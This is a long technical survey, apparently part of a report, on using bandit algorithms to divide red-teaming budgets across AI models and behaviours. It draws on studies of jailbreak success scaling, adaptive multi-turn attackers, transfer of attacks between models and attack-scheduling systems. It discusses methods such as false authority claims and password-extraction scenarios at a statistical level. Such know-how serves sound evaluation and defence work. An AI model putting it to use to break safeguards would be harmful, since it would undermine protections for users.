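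A player who doesn't know the curves can do nearly as well by trying each option once and then always choosing the one whose latest reward was highest. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, this player's total reward is at most one unit per option below that of a player who knows the curves, however long the game lasts.

That guarantee assumes the player sees each reward exactly. If the observations can be off by up to ε, the possible loss grows by ε with every turn, and a red team's counts from small blocks are very noisy. But *Rotting Bandits Are No Harder Than Stochastic Ones* describes a method that handles random noise by averaging each option's results over windows of several lengths. Its central result is that learning with declining rewards is no harder than learning with constant ones. So theory supports using discounted rewards or something similar when a red team's returns only decline,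 as long as the reward measures what the team wants.

### How success builds up over many attempts

The same arithmetic applies if each harmful request is one possible failure. The forecasting formula that Feng and colleagues use, described in the last section, comes from a model of this kind. In their method, SABER, each request has its own fixed chance of success, θ. A Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters α and β, describes how these chances vary across requests. The share of requests that survive N attempts is the average of (1 − θ)ᴺ, and for large N

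share still unbroken after N attempts ≈ C × N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. The exponent α is small when many requests have almost no chance of success. Every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unbroken share by 10^(−α), which is 0.79 if α = 0.1 and 0.40 if α = 0.4.

Suppose an attack has succeeded on 20% of requests against each of two targets after 100 attempts per request. At 1,000 attempts, the formula gives about 36% for a target with α = 0.1 and 68% for one with α = 0.4. The second figure is too high, because the formula holds only when N is much larger than β, and β would be about 134 for that target. The correction that Feng and colleagues provide for such cases lowers it to about 57%, which still leaves a gap of about 21 percentage points between two targets with identical early results.

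The team could have seen the difference by counting how many times each broken request succeeded. In this model, a broken request would have succeeded an average of about four times in 100 attempts on the first target and about one and a half times on the second. When most broken requests have succeeded only once, many others are probably close to breaking.

The ranking of attack methods can also change with more attempts, for the same reason. A model trained to write attacks did better on the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini than random changes to the letters of a request. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. A scheduler that chose between the two after one attempt per request would have favoured the trained model, even though it did worse over 1,000 attempts.

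Feng and colleagues compared SABER with a simpler forecasting method, which treats a request that has failed in all 100 attempts as certain to keep failing. For the random changes, the simpler method predicted that 77% of requests would succeed within 1,000 attempts. SABER predicted 89%, much closer to the actual 93%. A scheduler that stops testing targets because they have produced no successes so far makes the same mistake as the simpler method.

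Early results can also make a target look weaker than it is. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain that easy requests may produce a steep early curve that reveals little about the hard ones. Suppose the share of requests still unbroken after k attempts is 0.4/k + 0.1/k^0.1. Success rises from 50% after one attempt to 88% after ten. If the unbroken share kept shrinking by the same factor with each tenfold increase in attempts, success would reach 99.3% after 1,000 attempts. The true figure is 95%, so about seven times as many requests survive as predicted.

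Kazdan and colleagues give extra attempts to the requests that seem hardest, because a forecast for thousands of attempts hardly changes whether a request's chance of success per attempt is 25% or 75%. In simulations with many easy requests and a few very hard ones, this beat equal sampling by a wide margin, although they couldn't isolate the benefit on real data. Feng and colleagues found that uneven budgets made forecasts worse, but their budgets varied at random. So uneven effort can help with forecasting if the extra attempts go to requests with no successes so far, whereas a scheduler that follows success would move attempts away from them.

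In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the fixed exponent. In Biroli's model, fewer requests have chances of success extremely close to zero, and the exponent rises slowly with N. A value of α fitted to early results would then underestimate success at very large budgets. Earlier research reported that success eventually speeds up to an exponential pace, which Biroli attributes to small sets of requests. Once only the hardest request in a set is left, its chance of surviving N attempts is (1 − θ)ᴺ, which falls exponentially.

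Neither model produces a rising discovery rate. If every request keeps a fixed chance of success, the rate must fall however those chances are spread, so the models differ only in how fast it falls. Both models also leave out attackers that learn from earlier attempts, and Kazdan and colleagues state this exclusion explicitly.

### When the attacker learns

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested attackers that do learn. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which an attacking model tries to make an AI assistant break a rule, for example by revealing a previous user's password. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and has a record of all the earlier ones, while the defending model starts each round without one. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests altogether.

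Depending on the defender, the attackers had succeeded in 0% to 1% of contests after the first round and in 7.9% to 16.8% by the fifteenth. Each contest ended at its first success, so the rise in these totals shows when the successes came.

| Rounds | First successes | Per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2–3 | 32 | 16 |
| 4–5 | 13 | 6.5 |
| 6–10 | 37 | 7.4 |
| 11–15 | 23 | 4.6 |

If attempts were independent with fixed chances of success, neither round 2 nor round 3 would be expected to produce more successes than round 1. Even at a constant rate, the probability of three or fewer of the first 35 successes falling in round 1 is less than one in a thousand. The rate therefore did rise, and then it fell. A scheduler that dropped a scenario after one failed round would have missed nearly all the successes.

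Jain and colleagues also ran a control to separate learning from retrying. On three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests. Attackers without that history succeeded in none of 36, with the same limit of 15 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each played half of the contests as the attacker, but Opus had 11 of the 13 successes and GPT-5.4 had two. Whether returns rise seems to depend heavily on the attacker, so a team can't assume that a rise it saw with one attacker will happen with another.

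A higher success rate doesn't always bring more distinct findings. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one model to attack another and rewarded it only for success. Attacks that most resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that most resembled earlier failures, so the reward favored repetition. When the defender stayed fixed, the variety of attacks fell to about half its original level after 12 training updates. It fell more slowly, to 89%, when the defender was learning too. Each figure comes from a single training run with small, older models. Still, a scheduler that rewards successes creates the same incentive.

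Counting distinct prompts wouldn't reveal such a narrowing, because two differently worded prompts may exploit the same weakness. Jain and colleagues report that three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, with three times the effort. But no two successful inputs were identical, so their count of distinct inputs is the same as the number of successes.

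### Long conversations and repeated tries

When an attack is spread over a conversation, its success rate may rise over the turns because it builds on what the model has already accepted, or merely because it gets more chances. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn methods under their original budgets, which allowed up to 50 exchanges, and under a common limit of 10 exchanges with no restarts. Under the common limit, the success rates of three methods fell by 12 to 36 percentage points, depending on the target, while those of the other two changed by less than 8. Much of the apparent benefit of conversation in the first three methods therefore came from the number of tries.

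Zhang, Wei and colleagues also compared a method that uses a new strategy in each run with one that repeats a single strategy and relies on randomness to vary the conversation. The single-strategy method reached a high success rate within a few runs, and the new-strategy method caught up later. A team that stopped after the first few runs would have recorded a gap that mostly closed with more runs.

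Extra turns may add little for a trained attacker. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), trained attackers limited to a single turn reached a peak success rate of 73.1%, compared with 77.4% for those allowed up to three. This result may not apply to attacks that need many more than three turns.

A defending model can also become harder to attack as a conversation continues. When Jain and colleagues let the defender remember earlier rounds, the attackers' success rate fell from 57% to 31%. In that test, the attackers' instructions still described a defender that forgets; with instructions written for one that remembers, the rate was 15%. A team that tests in one long session may therefore see returns fall on a target that the same attacker would have broken over several fresh sessions.

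The AI Security Institute's times for human experts, quoted earlier, were 10 minutes for one kind of jailbreak and about 5 hours for another. These times don't show whether the chance of success rose during the work. A five-hour jailbreak could come from a small, steady chance of success or from four hours of groundwork. Records of many such times would help distinguish these explanations. If the chance were steady and the average time were five hours, about 18% of jailbreaks would come within the first hour, and a set of 20 would include none that early only about 2% of the time. A team that recorded such a set would have fairly good evidence of groundwork.

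### Transfer between targets and changes to them

A finding on one target can raise the discovery rate on another that nobody has tested. Jain and colleagues took 62 successful series of attack inputs and replayed each one three times against each of the three defenders. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the original defender and in 12% of trials on a different one.

The average combines very different rates for the two directions of transfer. Inputs that had worked on GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while inputs that had worked on Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. The first rate is uncertain because the 36 trials used just 12 series, but the gap is still large enough to matter. A team testing both models would get more from trying its GPT-5.4 findings on Gemini than the reverse.

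Testing transfer also takes few model calls. A replay trial took about seven on average, whereas a new contest took about 14 rounds, each with one call to the attacker and one to the defender. Replays across targets succeeded 12% of the time, close to the 11% for new contests, but the comparison favors replay because the replayed inputs all came from scenarios in which an attack had already succeeded. Even so, running a few replays after each confirmed finding would add few calls and could bring back a target that the scheduler had stopped testing.

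Updates to a target can raise or lower its returns. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defenders' instructions, telling them to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. Across six scenarios, successes fell from 110 in 270 contests to 70. In two scenarios that relied on false claims of authority, they fell from 13 and 10 out of 45 to none. In the scenario with the previous user's password, they stayed at 18 out of 45. A team that had ranked these scenarios before the change would have needed to retest them, because it could not have predicted any of these three results from the average drop.

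In bandit theory, an option is "rested" if its reward changes only when the player chooses it, and "restless" if its reward changes as time passes (Metelli, Trovò and colleagues, *Stochastic Rising Bandits*, 2022). A campaign can easily include both targets that run out of new failures, which are rested, and targets that their developers may patch at any moment, which are restless.

The combination is hard even when rewards only decline. Suppose a team has eight hours. Target A yields one finding an hour until its developer patches it four hours into the campaign. Target B yields two an hour but may run out of findings after four hours of testing. If B does run out, testing A first and then B produces 4 + 8 = 12 findings, while starting with B produces only 8. If B doesn't run out, spending all eight hours on B produces 16, while starting with A produces 12. The team can't know which order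 is right until it has used half its time. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) proves that in the worst case any strategy's losses under this combination grow in proportion to the length of the campaign. Asking the developer when the next update is due would help more than a better scheduler.

### Why rising returns are harder

Greedy allocation can fail badly when rewards rise. In an example from Heidari and colleagues, one option always gives a reward of 0.1, and the other gives i/T the i-th time it is chosen, where T is the total number of turns. With T = 100, the second option gives 0.01 the first time and 1 the last time. Choosing it every time yields 50.5 in total, compared with 10 for the steady option. A greedy player who tried each option once would get 0.1 from the first and 0.01 from the second, and would never return to the second.

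Heidari and colleagues found a way round this for rewards that rise by smaller and smaller steps. After a few turns on each option, the player calculates a cautious total for it, as if its reward stopped rising now, and a hopeful total, as if its reward kept rising at the latest pace until it reached the maximum. The player drops an option once its hopeful total is below another's cautious total. For any fixed set of reward curves, the average loss per turn shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer.

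The method depends on the shrinking steps. If an option that has produced no reward for 50 turns can start producing rewards on the 51st, its past results put no limit on its future value. Metelli and colleagues prove that without shrinking steps, losses can grow in proportion to the number of turns under any strategy. The player must either spend turns on an option that may never improve or risk leaving one that would have become the best.

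Even when each step up is smaller than the last, having many options is a problem if the budget is fixed. Blum and Ravichandran prove in *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* that with k rising options, any randomized strategy can fall short of the best possible reward by a factor on the order of √k. For deterministic strategies the factor is on the order of k, according to the survey of earlier results in *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025). These are worst cases, and the shortfall on real targets may be much smaller. A red team's returns may also rise and then fall, as they did in *Adaptive Adversaries*, and Heidari and colleagues left that case open.

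### A breakthrough in eight blocks

In a hypothetical example, a team has eight blocks of effort to divide between two targets. Target A yields 5 findings in its first block, then 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 in the next six. Target B yields nothing in its first three blocks. Either the attackers find a way in during the fourth and get 12 findings, or they find nothing at all. The greedy rule tries each target once and then stays with A, so it never reaches B's fourth block.

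| Blocks on A | Blocks on B | Findings if B pays | Findings if B never pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (greedy) | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 6 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 (equal shares) | 4 | 23 | 11 |

If q is the chance that B turns out to be productive, equal allocation yields an average of 11 + 12q discoveries, which is more than the greedy rule's 14 when q is above one quarter.

The allocations in the two middle rows do worse than greedy in either case. Extra effort on B is wasted unless it reaches the fourth block, so a floor of two or three blocks would reduce the number of findings with no chance of a breakthrough. A team that wants to allow for slow targets therefore has to know roughly how slow they are.

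The chance of a breakthrough needed to justify continuing on B falls with each block spent there. After one block without findings, reaching the fourth means giving up three blocks on A, worth one finding each, so the chance has to exceed 3/12. After two such blocks the threshold is 2/12, and after three it is 1/12. A team that was right to start on B should therefore usually continue to the fourth block, unless the lack of findings has made a breakthrough less likely.

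Equal shares lose their advantage when the same budget covers more slow targets. With three targets like B and one like A, eight blocks allow two per target. That is too few for any breakthrough, so the team finds only A's first 8. The greedy rule tries all four targets and finds 12. If the team picks one of the three slow targets at random and divides its effort equally between that target and A, it finds 11 + 12q, which is more than greedy finds when q exceeds 1/12. With many slow targets, it can be better to choose a few at random and stay with them than to divide the budget among all the targets.

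The result depends on how many distinct weaknesses a breakthrough reveals as well as on how likely it is. If the 12 successes on B come from only 6 distinct weaknesses, equal shares win only if the chance of a breakthrough is above one half. If they come from 3, equal shares can at best tie. The narrowing that Tava observed suggests this could happen, because an attacker that has just found a way in tends to use it again. A team might still want B's findings because of their severity or because it has to report on both targets.

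The chance of a breakthrough has to be estimated from past campaigns. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, 910 contests had no success in the first three rounds, and 73 of these (8%) had one by the fifteenth. The rate was 4% when Claude Opus 4.6 was defending and 12% when Gemini 2.5 Pro was. All three rates are well below one quarter, so with similar odds the greedy rule would do better in the two-target example. At 8%, a breakthrough would have to lead to about 37 distinct findings, or a few much more serious ones, to make up for the three blocks taken from A.

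## How adaptive selection has performed in red-teaming

Red teams have used bandit algorithms against AI systems, mostly to choose which attack to try next on a given model. One of the most direct comparisons with equal selection comes from RedTWIZ, which Horal and colleagues built for the 2025 Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a contest where some teams attacked AI coding assistants and others defended them. An attacking team could hold only a limited number of conversations with each defender and didn't know in advance which attack strategies would work. RedTWIZ treats each strategy as an option in a bandit problem and counts each attack that judge models label successful as a reward.

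### Four ways to pick the next attack

Horal and colleagues compared four planners by simulating the contest. Each simulation began with 200 conversations that cycled through seven strategies, giving each strategy about 29 attempts. A planner then chose the strategy for each of another 200 conversations. One planner kept cycling, and the other three used ε-greedy with ε = 0.3, UCB and Thompson sampling, respectively.

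UCB stands for upper confidence bound. It adds a bonus to each strategy's observed success rate and picks the strategy with the highest score:

score of strategy i = success rate of i + c × √(ln n / nᵢ)

n is the total number of attempts so far, nᵢ is the number that used strategy i, and c scales the bonus. The bonus is large for a strategy with few attempts because its true success rate could be much higher than the observed one.

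Suppose that after 200 attempts one strategy has succeeded 24 times out of 28 and another 16 times out of 29. With c = 2, the value in RedTWIZ, their scores are about 1.73 and 1.41, so UCB selects the first. But the first strategy's bonus shrinks each time the planner uses it. If these were the only two strategies and the first kept succeeding at the same rate, UCB would return to the second after about 41 more attempts.

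Thompson sampling explores by chance. For each strategy it draws a random success rate from a Beta distribution:

θᵢ ~ Beta(1 + successes of i, 1 + failures of i)

It then picks the strategy with the highest draw. The distribution is wide after a few attempts and narrows around the observed rate with more attempts, so a strategy with little evidence sometimes gets a high draw and is tried again. In the same example, the weaker strategy would get the higher draw less than 1% of the time.

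| Model attacked | Equal turns | ε-greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 85% | 84% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 29% | 57% | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 80% | 85% | 87.5% | 87% |

All three models date from 2024, so these success rates are weak evidence about current systems. The differences between planners are still informative, but only the gains on Claude are clearly larger than chance would produce. Those gains are at least 28 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5. On Nova Pro the gains are between one and two standard errors.

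The gain on Llama may be smaller than it looks. Horal and colleagues report 156 successes for equal turns, but their counts for the seven strategies add up to 164, or 82%. If 164 is right, the adaptive planners gained only two or three percentage points, which is less than one standard error.

A planner can't do better than its best strategy, so the most it can gain over equal turns is the difference between the best strategy's success rate and the average rate. On Llama there was little to gain, because five of the seven strategies succeeded more than 80% of the time under equal turns. On Claude there was a lot to gain. Equal turns succeeded 29% of the time and Thompson sampling 70.5%, so at least one strategy must have succeeded at least 70.5% of the time in the Thompson sampling run.

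### What the success rates leave out

The adaptive planners had nearly the same success rate on Llama but divided their attempts among the strategies very differently. The ε-greedy planner used 147 of its 200 attempts on one strategy, while Thompson sampling used 121 on the same one and UCB used 57. Thompson sampling never tried a strategy that had succeeded 25 times out of 28 under equal turns. Horal and colleagues chose UCB for the contest partly because it kept using a wider range of attacks. They didn't count distinct weaknesses, so the experiment can't show whether using a wider range of attacks found more of them.

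They also tested a second planner, which chose among ten kinds of cyber harm, such as ransomware and phishing, while UCB still chose the strategy. Each kind of harm is a behaviour, so this planner did move effort between targets, although all of them were in one model. Giving each kind of harm equal turns led to success in 84% of attempts, compared with 87.5% for the best planner, ε-greedy. If each planner had 200 attempts, as seems likely from the percentages, that gain is about one standard error.

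The planners also differed on where Llama seemed weakest. The ε-greedy planner selected computer worms 24% of the time, compared with 10.5% for Thompson sampling, which selected ransomware most often, at 27%. Early luck may explain much of this difference.

The contest results don't isolate the effect of planning. RedTWIZ scored 27.83% in the first tournament, with four strategies and no planner. It scored 34.93% in the second, after Horal and colleagues added a planner and three more strategies. In the third, with a second planner added, the score fell to 12.29%, which they attribute partly to more resistant defenders. A planner can only choose among the attacks it has, and the defenders had improved against those.

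Even the adaptive system divided its effort equally among models. In the second tournament, it made 200 attacks on each of five defenders and adapted only the choice of attack. Its success rates against them ranged from 15.5% to 66%.

The RedTWIZ planner didn't always favor the more successful strategy. Against one defender, it used one strategy 111 times with a 25% success rate and another 69 times with a 44% success rate. One possible reason is that the planner relied on its own judges, which made mistakes, while the final scores used Amazon's annotation guidelines.

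### Choosing an attack and choosing a target

Suppose attack A succeeds 60% of the time on a model and attack B succeeds 10% of the time. A team that only wants to show that the model can fail can drop B, though it may miss weaknesses that only B exposes. But if the two success rates come from attacks on two different models, a team that stops testing the second model learns nothing more about whether that model is safe. Good results from adaptively choosing attacks are therefore weak evidence for adaptively moving effort between targets.

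Most of the evidence is about selecting attacks. An early example, *GPTFUZZER* (2023), borrowed seed selection from fuzzing and used attack templates as seeds. With a budget of 50,000 queries against Llama 2 7B, the five best templates found by giving seeds equal turns together got the model to comply with 59 of 100 harmful requests. The five best found with UCB succeeded on 81, and the five best found with a tree search designed to explore more widely succeeded on 87. Concentrating queries on promising templates suits a team that wants a few strong ones, because it doesn't need to learn much about the weak ones.

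*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate attacker for each of ten prompt styles and used a bandit to choose among them. The reward was a safety classifier's verdict on the target's reply. Against GPT-4o, also an old model, the UCB version succeeded on 93.3% of requests within ten attempts, compared with 82.4% for the best rival method. On the first attempt it did worse, at 29.8% against 48.2%.

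These comparisons are with other attack methods, not with equal use of the ten styles, so they don't show how much the bandit helped. It may have helped little over ten attempts. UCB normally tries every option once before repeating any, so if it starts afresh for each request, its first ten attempts use each style once. The main results also measure attack success and prompt readability, not how many different weaknesses the prompts exposed.

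*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* gives a better test of feedback on newer models. It compared Thompson sampling with the fixed order described earlier, which is based on past success. It then repeated the comparison without past results, which made the fixed order random. The table shows how often the first attack on a request succeeded.

| Model | Order by past success | Thompson sampling with past results | Random order | Thompson sampling without past results |
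|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92% | 86% | 15% | 78% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 59% | 50% | 18% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 43% | 5% | 40% |

Feedback helped greatly when no past results were available, but when they were, it made the first attempt worse on two of the three models. Within five attempts, Thompson sampling was level with the fixed order on DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 and three points behind on Gemma. One likely reason is that Thompson sampling counted past results from 50 requests as only five attempts with each attack, so its random draws often put a weaker attack first.

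Feedback became more useful when the records no longer matched the system. On GPT-5.2 with the added content filter, Thompson sampling succeeded within five attempts 25% of the time, compared with 19% for the fixed order. A team with good records of a similar system may therefore gain little from adaptation until the system changes.

Each request counted once, however many attacks would have worked on it, and had a limit of five attempts. The scheduler could change the order of the attacks but couldn't move attempts from one request to another.

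### More successes, but not always more variety

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, let a bandit choose the request as well as the attack. They took 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics from a public collection, which makes about 672 million pairs. That is too many to try even once each, so the scheduler has to generalise from the pairs it has tried. A small neural network uses the meaning of a pair's two texts to predict how likely the pair is to succeed, and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. On each trial, the system draws 500 random pairs and uses a form of Thompson sampling to pick one. An attacking model then writes a prompt from that pair, and a safety classifier judges the reply.

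Zymet and colleagues blocked any pair that had already succeeded, so the bandit couldn't get more reward by repeating it. They compared two versions of the bandit, a cautious one that explored more and an aggressive one, with random selection of pairs. Each of the three methods had 10,000 trials per model. The table shows the results for the two larger models.

| Model and method | Successes | Distinct requests | Distinct tactics | Average similarity of successful requests |
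|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, random | 876 | 864 | 876 | 0.146 |
| Llama 3 70B, cautious | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3 70B, aggressive | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 | 0.240 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, random | 1,830 | 1,763 | 1,696 | 0.164 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, cautious | 2,465 | 2,240 | 2,136 | 0.155 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, aggressive | 5,579 | 1,900 | 3,435 | 0.240 |

On Llama 3 70B, the aggressive version had five times as many successes as random choice but broke only 22% more distinct requests. The cautious version had about a third as many successes as the aggressive one, yet it broke 53% more distinct requests than random choice. The requests that worked for the aggressive version were also more alike.

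The cautious version is best on both models if the team counts distinct requests, but the aggressive version is best by a wide margin if the team counts distinct tactics. A team that wants to know which harmful behaviours a model will assist with should count requests, while one collecting examples to train a defence may prefer to count tactics. Neither count gives the number of separate weaknesses. No one confirmed the successes by hand, and Zymet and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have missed some successes and counted some failures as successes.

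Some of what the bandit learned carried over to other models. After training on Mistral 7B, the aggressive version succeeded in 25% of trials on Llama 3 70B with no further training, compared with 9% for random pairs and 45% for a bandit trained on Llama 3 70B.

### Moving effort between behaviours and scenarios

Two studies from 2026 adaptively choose among things closer to what a red team would call targets. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a system from Microsoft Research, uses Thompson sampling to choose among 12 categories of risk, such as hallucination or an AI agent taking more permissions than it needs. The reward is a judge model's verdict that the target failed. The seven models tested, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each received the same number of tests.

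CART found higher failure rates than a fixed set of prompts on every model where a comparison was available. But besides choosing which categories to test, CART rewrote the prompts based on earlier replies, while the baseline sent them unchanged. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of choosing better categories from the benefit of writing better prompts.

In 49 runs against Kimi K2.6, the failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%, depending on which models wrote and judged the tests. The choice of test-writing model accounted for 74% of the variation and the choice of judge for 6%. A red team might gain more from trying a different test-writing model than from improving its scheduler.

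CART also requires each new test to differ from recent ones, for example in its language or setting, but Zhang, Lv and colleagues don't report how many separate weaknesses the tests found. In some areas the adaptive run found less than the fixed prompts did. Kimi's average risk score for following instructions was 0.17 in the adaptive run and 0.52 with fixed prompts, on a scale that goes up to 5. The two sets of tests differed, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a team that saw only the adaptive run would have rated that weakness as minor.

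Maji and Ghose Chowdhury used a cleaner baseline. They replayed airline trials to compare their schedulers directly with equal turns, although the simulated customers weren't trying to make the agent fail. At 50 trials, a simple ε-greedy rule achieved much of the reported advantage. It multiplied each scenario's severity by its observed failure rate and found 82% of what a perfect scheduler could have found, compared with 86% for their main scheduler.

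The advantage might also disappear if repeated failures in the same scenario didn't count. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's cost figures imply that the main scheduler found about 44 failures in 50 trials and equal turns about 22. (The scheduler's failures were also more severe, averaging 4.9 on the five-point scale against 2.9.) Equal turns never repeated a scenario, because there were 70 scenarios and only 50 trials, so its 22 failures came from 22 different scenarios. Some scenarios had as many as 17 recorded trials, so the scheduler's 44 failures could have come from as few as three. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury don't report how many scenarios those failures came from, and they caution that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more diverse ones.

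The table compares the recent studies on what they chose, rewarded and measured.

| Study | What the scheduler chose | Reward | Baseline | Measure of variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horal and colleagues | Attack strategy and kind of harm | Judges' verdict | Equal turns | Spread of attempts only |
| Ziakas and colleagues | Attack style | Classifier's verdict | Other attack methods | None in the main results |
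| *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* | Order of attacks | Whether the attack succeeded | Order by past success, or random order | None |
| Zymet and colleagues | Pair of request and tactic | Classifier's verdict | Random pairs | Distinct requests and tactics, and similarity |
| Zhang, Lv and colleagues | Category of risk | Judge's verdict | Fixed prompts | Variation required, weaknesses not counted |
| Maji and Ghose Chowdhury | Scenario | Failure weighted by severity | Equal turns | None |

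No published study appears to have compared adaptive with equal division of a red-teaming budget across models, behaviours or contexts by counting distinct, human-confirmed findings. In the closest test in fuzzing, Liu and Tong's work on smart contracts, schedulers that used feedback did no better than equal division.

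## Setting up and running a campaign over many targets

With so little evidence for adaptive division between targets, a cautious team would allocate only part of its budget according to results. In this invented example, a team has four models, A to D, and three behaviours to test on each, which makes 12 targets, and a budget worth 12,000 attempts. It sets aside 6,000 for a floor, the minimum that every target gets whatever the results. It allocates another 3,600 according to results and 1,200 to targets picked at random, and spends the last 1,200 on having people confirm findings.

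### Targets, costs and severity

The team started with five models but merged two of them after finding that they were the same model sold under two names. Each extra target needs its own minimum allocation, so with a fixed budget, adding targets makes the tests of each one shallower. CSET lists the choice between depth and breadth among the questions to settle before choosing tools.

Which targets to merge isn't always obvious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but Fable has stricter safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A team might reasonably treat the two as one target when testing for false legal advice and as two when testing for help with hacking. If unsure, it can try a few findings from each product on the other and merge the two if nearly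 all of them work in both directions. Behaviours can overlap too. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury treated their 70 airline scenarios as independent but acknowledge that scenarios with the same policy or type of operation probably share ways of failing.

The next step is to choose a unit of cost. In the example, an attempt costs $0.50, including the judge's verdict, and a human review costs $2. One review therefore counts as four attempts, and the budget of 1,200 attempts set aside for confirmation covers 300 reviews. The team reserves 120 of these to audit ten unflagged outputs per target, which leaves 180 for flagged outputs.

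The accounts should include the scheduler, which can use more tokens (word fragments) than the attacks it schedules. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, a language model that ranked attacks on GPT-5.2 used about 11,900 input and output tokens per request, while the attacks themselves used about 3,400. Its ranking raised success within five attempts only from 77% to 79% without the content filter, but from 19% to 28% with it. About 90% of the ranking model's input came from a cache, which usually makes input cheaper.

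The team then assigns each behaviour to a severity tier before any testing. Help with hacking is high severity (weight 10), leaking private data is medium (weight 3), and false legal advice is low (weight 1). Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also fixed their scores in advance, using a rule based on the task, and didn't revise them in response to failures. They warn that a wrong or incomplete score could lead a scheduler to undertest the scenarios that matter most.

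A team can also grade severity after it finds a failure, and use the grades to correct its tiers. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how much ability an attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. If a legal-advice finding proved as serious as a hacking one, the team should move the legal-advice target up a tier and top up its floor from the adaptive share.

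### How large a floor to set

If a failure has probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses p = 0.005. The last column assumes that all four models have such a failure and gives the chance of finding all four.

| Attempts per target | Found on one target | Found on all four models |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 63.3% | 16% |
| 500 | 91.8% | 71% |
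| 1,000 | 99.3% | 97% |

By the rule of three, the team needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs with probability p on each attempt. It can therefore set each floor by deciding how rare a failure it wants to catch.

| Behaviour | Weight | Rarest failure to catch | Floor per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with hacking | 10 | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| Leaking private data | 3 | 1% | 300 |
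| False legal advice | 1 | 1.5% | 200 |

The three floors add up to 1,500 attempts per model, or 6,000 in all.

The weights alone would justify a smaller gap between the tiers. Suppose every target had one failure with p = 0.005 and the team wanted to find as much total severity as possible. Under the best division, one more attempt adds the same expected severity, weight × p × (1 − p)ⁿ, on every target. A target with ten times the weight then gets about ln(10)/p, or 460, more attempts, and the best floors are about 733, 493 and 274. Doubling a weight adds only about 140 attempts relative to the other targets, whereas halving the failure rate the team wants to catch doubles the floor. Deciding how rare a failure the team needs to catch is therefore more useful than debating whether a weight should be 10 or 20.

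These figures assume independent attempts and a perfect judge. If the judge catches 75% of failures, 1,000 attempts are equivalent to about 750 with a perfect judge. If the attempts are rewordings of one prompt, they may be equivalent to far fewer independent attempts.

Cutting a high-severity target's floor after 100 attempts without a failure would save money, but there would still be a substantial chance that the target has one. Suppose the team starts out thinking there's an even chance that the target has a failure with p = 0.005 per attempt. After 100 attempts without a failure, that chance is still 38%. It falls to about 8% after 500 attempts and below 1% after 1,000. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury similarly say that a team should regard scenarios a scheduler has neglected as unexamined, not as safe.

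### The pilot and the first slice

The first 100 attempts on each target serve as a pilot and count toward its floor. They show whether the attacks run properly, how often the judge flags harmless outputs and how long reviews take. The remaining attempts come in three rounds.

| Stage | Floor | Adaptive | Random | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Round 1 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 400 | 4,000 |
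| Round 2 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 400 | 2,800 |
| Round 3 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 400 | 2,800 |

The team completes the floors for the medium and low tiers in round 1. The hacking targets get 300 floor attempts in every round, so the team is still testing them late in the campaign, when its attackers have learned more.

Before each round, the team estimates how many new confirmed findings each target will yield per 100 units of cost, where a unit is the price of one attempt. If e is the previous estimate, x the number of new confirmed findings since then, and c what the team has spent on the target since then, including reviews, then

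new estimate = (e + x) / (1 + c/100)

score = severity weight × new estimate

The previous estimate thus counts as 100 units of evidence, and old results fade as new ones arrive, much as they do in Boian.

The team takes its first estimates for all four new models from earlier campaigns on older models, where it found 0.1 hacking failures, 0.5 leaks and 1 piece of false advice per 100 units.

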